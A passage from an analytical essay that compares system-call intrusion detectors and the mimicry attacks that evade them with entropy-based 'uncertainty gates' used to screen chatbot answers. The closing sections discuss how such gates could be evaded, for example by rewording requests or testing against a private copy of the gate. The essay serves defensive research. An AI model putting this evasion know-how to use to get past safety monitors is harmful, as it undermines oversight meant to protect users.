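A longer window detects more anomalies but also raises more false alarms. Inoue and Somayaji (2007), in *Lookahead Pairs and Full Sequences*, measured this on 12 days of data from `named`, a program that looks up internet addresses. They compared stide's method with a looser one, *lookahead pairs*, which records which calls have appeared one place before each call, two places before it, and so on. This method accepts a sequence if each of its pairs has occurred before, even if the whole sequence has not.

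| Window length | False alarms per day, full sequences | False alarms per day, lookahead pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.07 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 34.24 | 0.94 |
| 32 | 1,534.08 | 7.11 |

The looser method raises fewer false alarms because it accepts far more behavior, which also gives an intruder many more ways to go unnoticed. With a window of six, it accepted about 9.4 million different sequences, while the full-sequence method accepted only 958. Neither method can detect an attack that reproduces a complete series of calls from normal use, however long the window.

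### Mimicry

*Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) describes *mimicry attacks*, in which an intruder disguises an attack so that the detector accepts it as the program's usual behavior. Wagner and Soto tested this on pH, a published detector that uses lookahead pairs. They adapted an existing attack so that it still worked but pH did not detect it.

They assumed that the attacker knew how the detector worked and could predict most of its record of normal behavior. This is reasonable for widely used software, because a program behaves much the same on similar computers, so an attacker can study it on another machine. They also assumed that the attacker could take control of the program without raising an alarm, but acknowledged that this isn't always possible.

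Their result is consistent with the earlier successes against known attacks, because attackers had little reason to hide from detectors of this kind before they were common. Wagner and Soto warned that widespread use would give attackers a reason to hide, and that attackers might then build evasion into automated tools that less skilled people could use.

### How defenders responded

One response was to examine the *arguments* of each call, such as the name of the file to open. Mutz, Valeur and colleagues (2006), in *Anomalous System Call Detection*, built a detector that learns what arguments normally look like, including their length, characters and structure. They compared it with four earlier methods on 25 attacks from a standard test set:

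| What the detector uses | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences of calls | 3 | 208 |
| Groups of calls, ignoring order | 3 | 116 |
| Distance to the nearest normal examples | 2 | 179 |
| Clusters of similar examples | 12 | 158 |
| Arguments | 0 | 39 |

The test was narrow because all 25 attacks exploited the same type of programming error in four programs. On a working email server, the argument detector raised 15 false alarms in five days.

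Mutz and colleagues also ran the attack that Wagner and Soto had used as their starting point, and the detector flagged 86 of its calls. They argue that the disguised version would also have been detected, because the detector evaluates each call separately and the disguise left the suspicious arguments unchanged. Their reasoning is convincing, but they tested only the original attack. They also accept that an intruder might imitate normal arguments. They suggest using the argument and sequence detectors together, so that one may still detect an attack that evades the other.

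In *On Gray-Box Program Tracking for Anomaly Detection* (2004), Gao, Reiter and Song studied detectors that also check which part of the program made each call and store more of what came before. For four server programs, they calculated the fewest calls that one attack would need to go undetected. On one version of the Apache web server, the attack needed 28 calls when the detector checked the chain of functions behind each call and stored one earlier state. When the detector stored two earlier states, the attack could not avoid detection.

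In a timing test, collecting this information made a long computing task take about 6% longer. Gao and colleagues recommend always checking it, although they show that a skilled attacker can forge it. Their comparison omits an important drawback of more detailed records, because they assumed that the detector had already seen all of the program's normal behavior. In practice, a more detailed record takes longer to complete, and any harmless behavior missing from it can cause a false alarm.

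Inoue and Somayaji (2006), in *What Happened to Anomaly Detection?*, made this tradeoff the center of their analysis. They compare what a detector accepts with what is actually safe:

- room for mimicry = behavior that the detector accepts but that isn't safe
- false alarms = safe behavior that the detector doesn't accept

Suppose a program can behave in 1,000 ways, of which 900 are safe. A detector accepts 880 of the safe behaviors and 40 of the harmful ones, so it raises false alarms on 20 safe behaviors and leaves 40 harmful ones that an attacker could use for mimicry. A stricter detector might accept only 5 harmful behaviors but also only 800 safe ones, raising false alarms on the other 100.

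Some detectors avoid false alarms by analyzing the program's code and accepting everything the code allows. Many of them also resist mimicry well because they track a lot of detail. But they can't detect an attack that misuses the program's own features, or a backdoor already in the code they analyzed. A detector that learns from normal use can catch such attacks if they make the program do something it rarely does.

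Inoue and Somayaji conclude that resistance to mimicry isn't worth a large loss in accuracy or in the range of attacks detected. They point out that only one of the attacks in the original 1996 tests could reasonably have used mimicry, since most of the others exploited features or mistakes already in the program. Somayaji helped develop both the original detector and pH, so the authors had some stake in defending the approach. The attacks they counted also came before detectors gave anyone a reason to use mimicry, so the count is weak evidence about what later attackers would do.

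Mimicry is also limited because an intruder doesn't control the program until the break-in has succeeded. The steps before that point can be unusual in ways that are hard to change. In tests on four Unix programs in 2008, between 3% and 25% of the sequences in an attack would still have been anomalous even if everything after the takeover had looked normal. A detector can therefore catch some intruders even if they would mimic normal behavior perfectly after the break-in.

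### How far the analogy goes

System-call detectors and uncertainty gates both treat the unusual as a sign of harm, so both can miss attacks that look ordinary and raise alarms about harmless novelties. The history of system-call detectors is good evidence that success against known attacks can hide this weakness. The sequence method detected real intrusions in 1996, and six years later researchers evaded a detector of the same type with an attack designed to get past it. But this history doesn't show how often attackers could evade an uncertainty gate.

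The limit on window length applies only partly to language models. While stide ignores everything before its window, a language model normally uses all the preceding text to predict the next token. In the toy example, a model could become less certain at "send" because "unlock" is still in its context. A gate that checks only the first few tokens of an answer has a similar limit. Checking every token removes that limit, but an answer that is harmful as a whole can still consist entirely of predictable tokens.

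A more basic difference is that stide stores a record of a particular program's past normal behavior, whereas a model's entropy depends on its training and the text so far. Entropy may be low for a dangerous procedure that resembles the training data, and high for a harmless poem on an odd subject. An uncertainty gate could therefore fail to trigger on a harmful answer even if the service had never produced anything like it. Alshaalan and Rodrigues's detector is closer to anomaly detection because it compares entropy with a baseline, but that baseline comes from one system prompt rather than a large record of normal requests.

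A true record of normal behavior would also be harder to use for a chatbot than for a Unix program. The program `named` produced only 958 different sequences of six system calls in a trace of more than six million calls. A chatbot writes about almost any subject in many styles, so a detector would have to accept a huge variety of text or raise constant false alarms. By Inoue and Somayaji's argument, accepting so much would leave a lot of room for mimicry. A harmful question in plain English may already look normal, whereas an intruder had to disguise an attack to match a fairly small set of sequences.

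On the other hand, defenders of language models can read the output. System calls reveal little about a program's purpose, since opening a file and sending its contents could be a backup or a theft. A chatbot's answer contains the harmful material itself, so a classifier can judge its meaning. Mutz and colleagues missed fewer attacks and had fewer false alarms when they examined the arguments of each call instead of the order of the calls, which suggests that this is a large advantage. A system loses much of this advantage if it runs the classifier only when an uncertainty gate triggers, because it then misses every harmful answer that doesn't trigger the gate.

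The weakness in the early steps of an intrusion also has only a partial equivalent in jailbreaks. A jailbreak may need a strange prompt, which a defense can examine before the model starts to answer. But a chatbot user writes the whole request and can often reword it freely, while an intruder has to exploit a particular flaw in a program.

Attackers may also know less about a chatbot's defenses. Wagner and Soto's attacker could predict most of the detector's record, but someone using a commercial chatbot usually can't see the model's uncertainty or the gate's threshold. Inoue and Somayaji tested a way to keep similar information from intruders. Their detector used a long window but checked only some randomly chosen positions in it. An intruder who didn't know the positions would have to match the whole window or find them by trial and error, which could take thousands of attempts and would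 probably alert an administrator. Checking ten positions in a window of 32 also reduced the full-sequence method's false alarms from 1,534 a day to about 16.

Hiding the gate's score would help most if the operator also recorded failed attempts. The operator could then see how often each user triggers the gate and investigate people who keep rewording a request until it passes. This would not work against an attacker who can test attempts on a private copy of the model and the gate.
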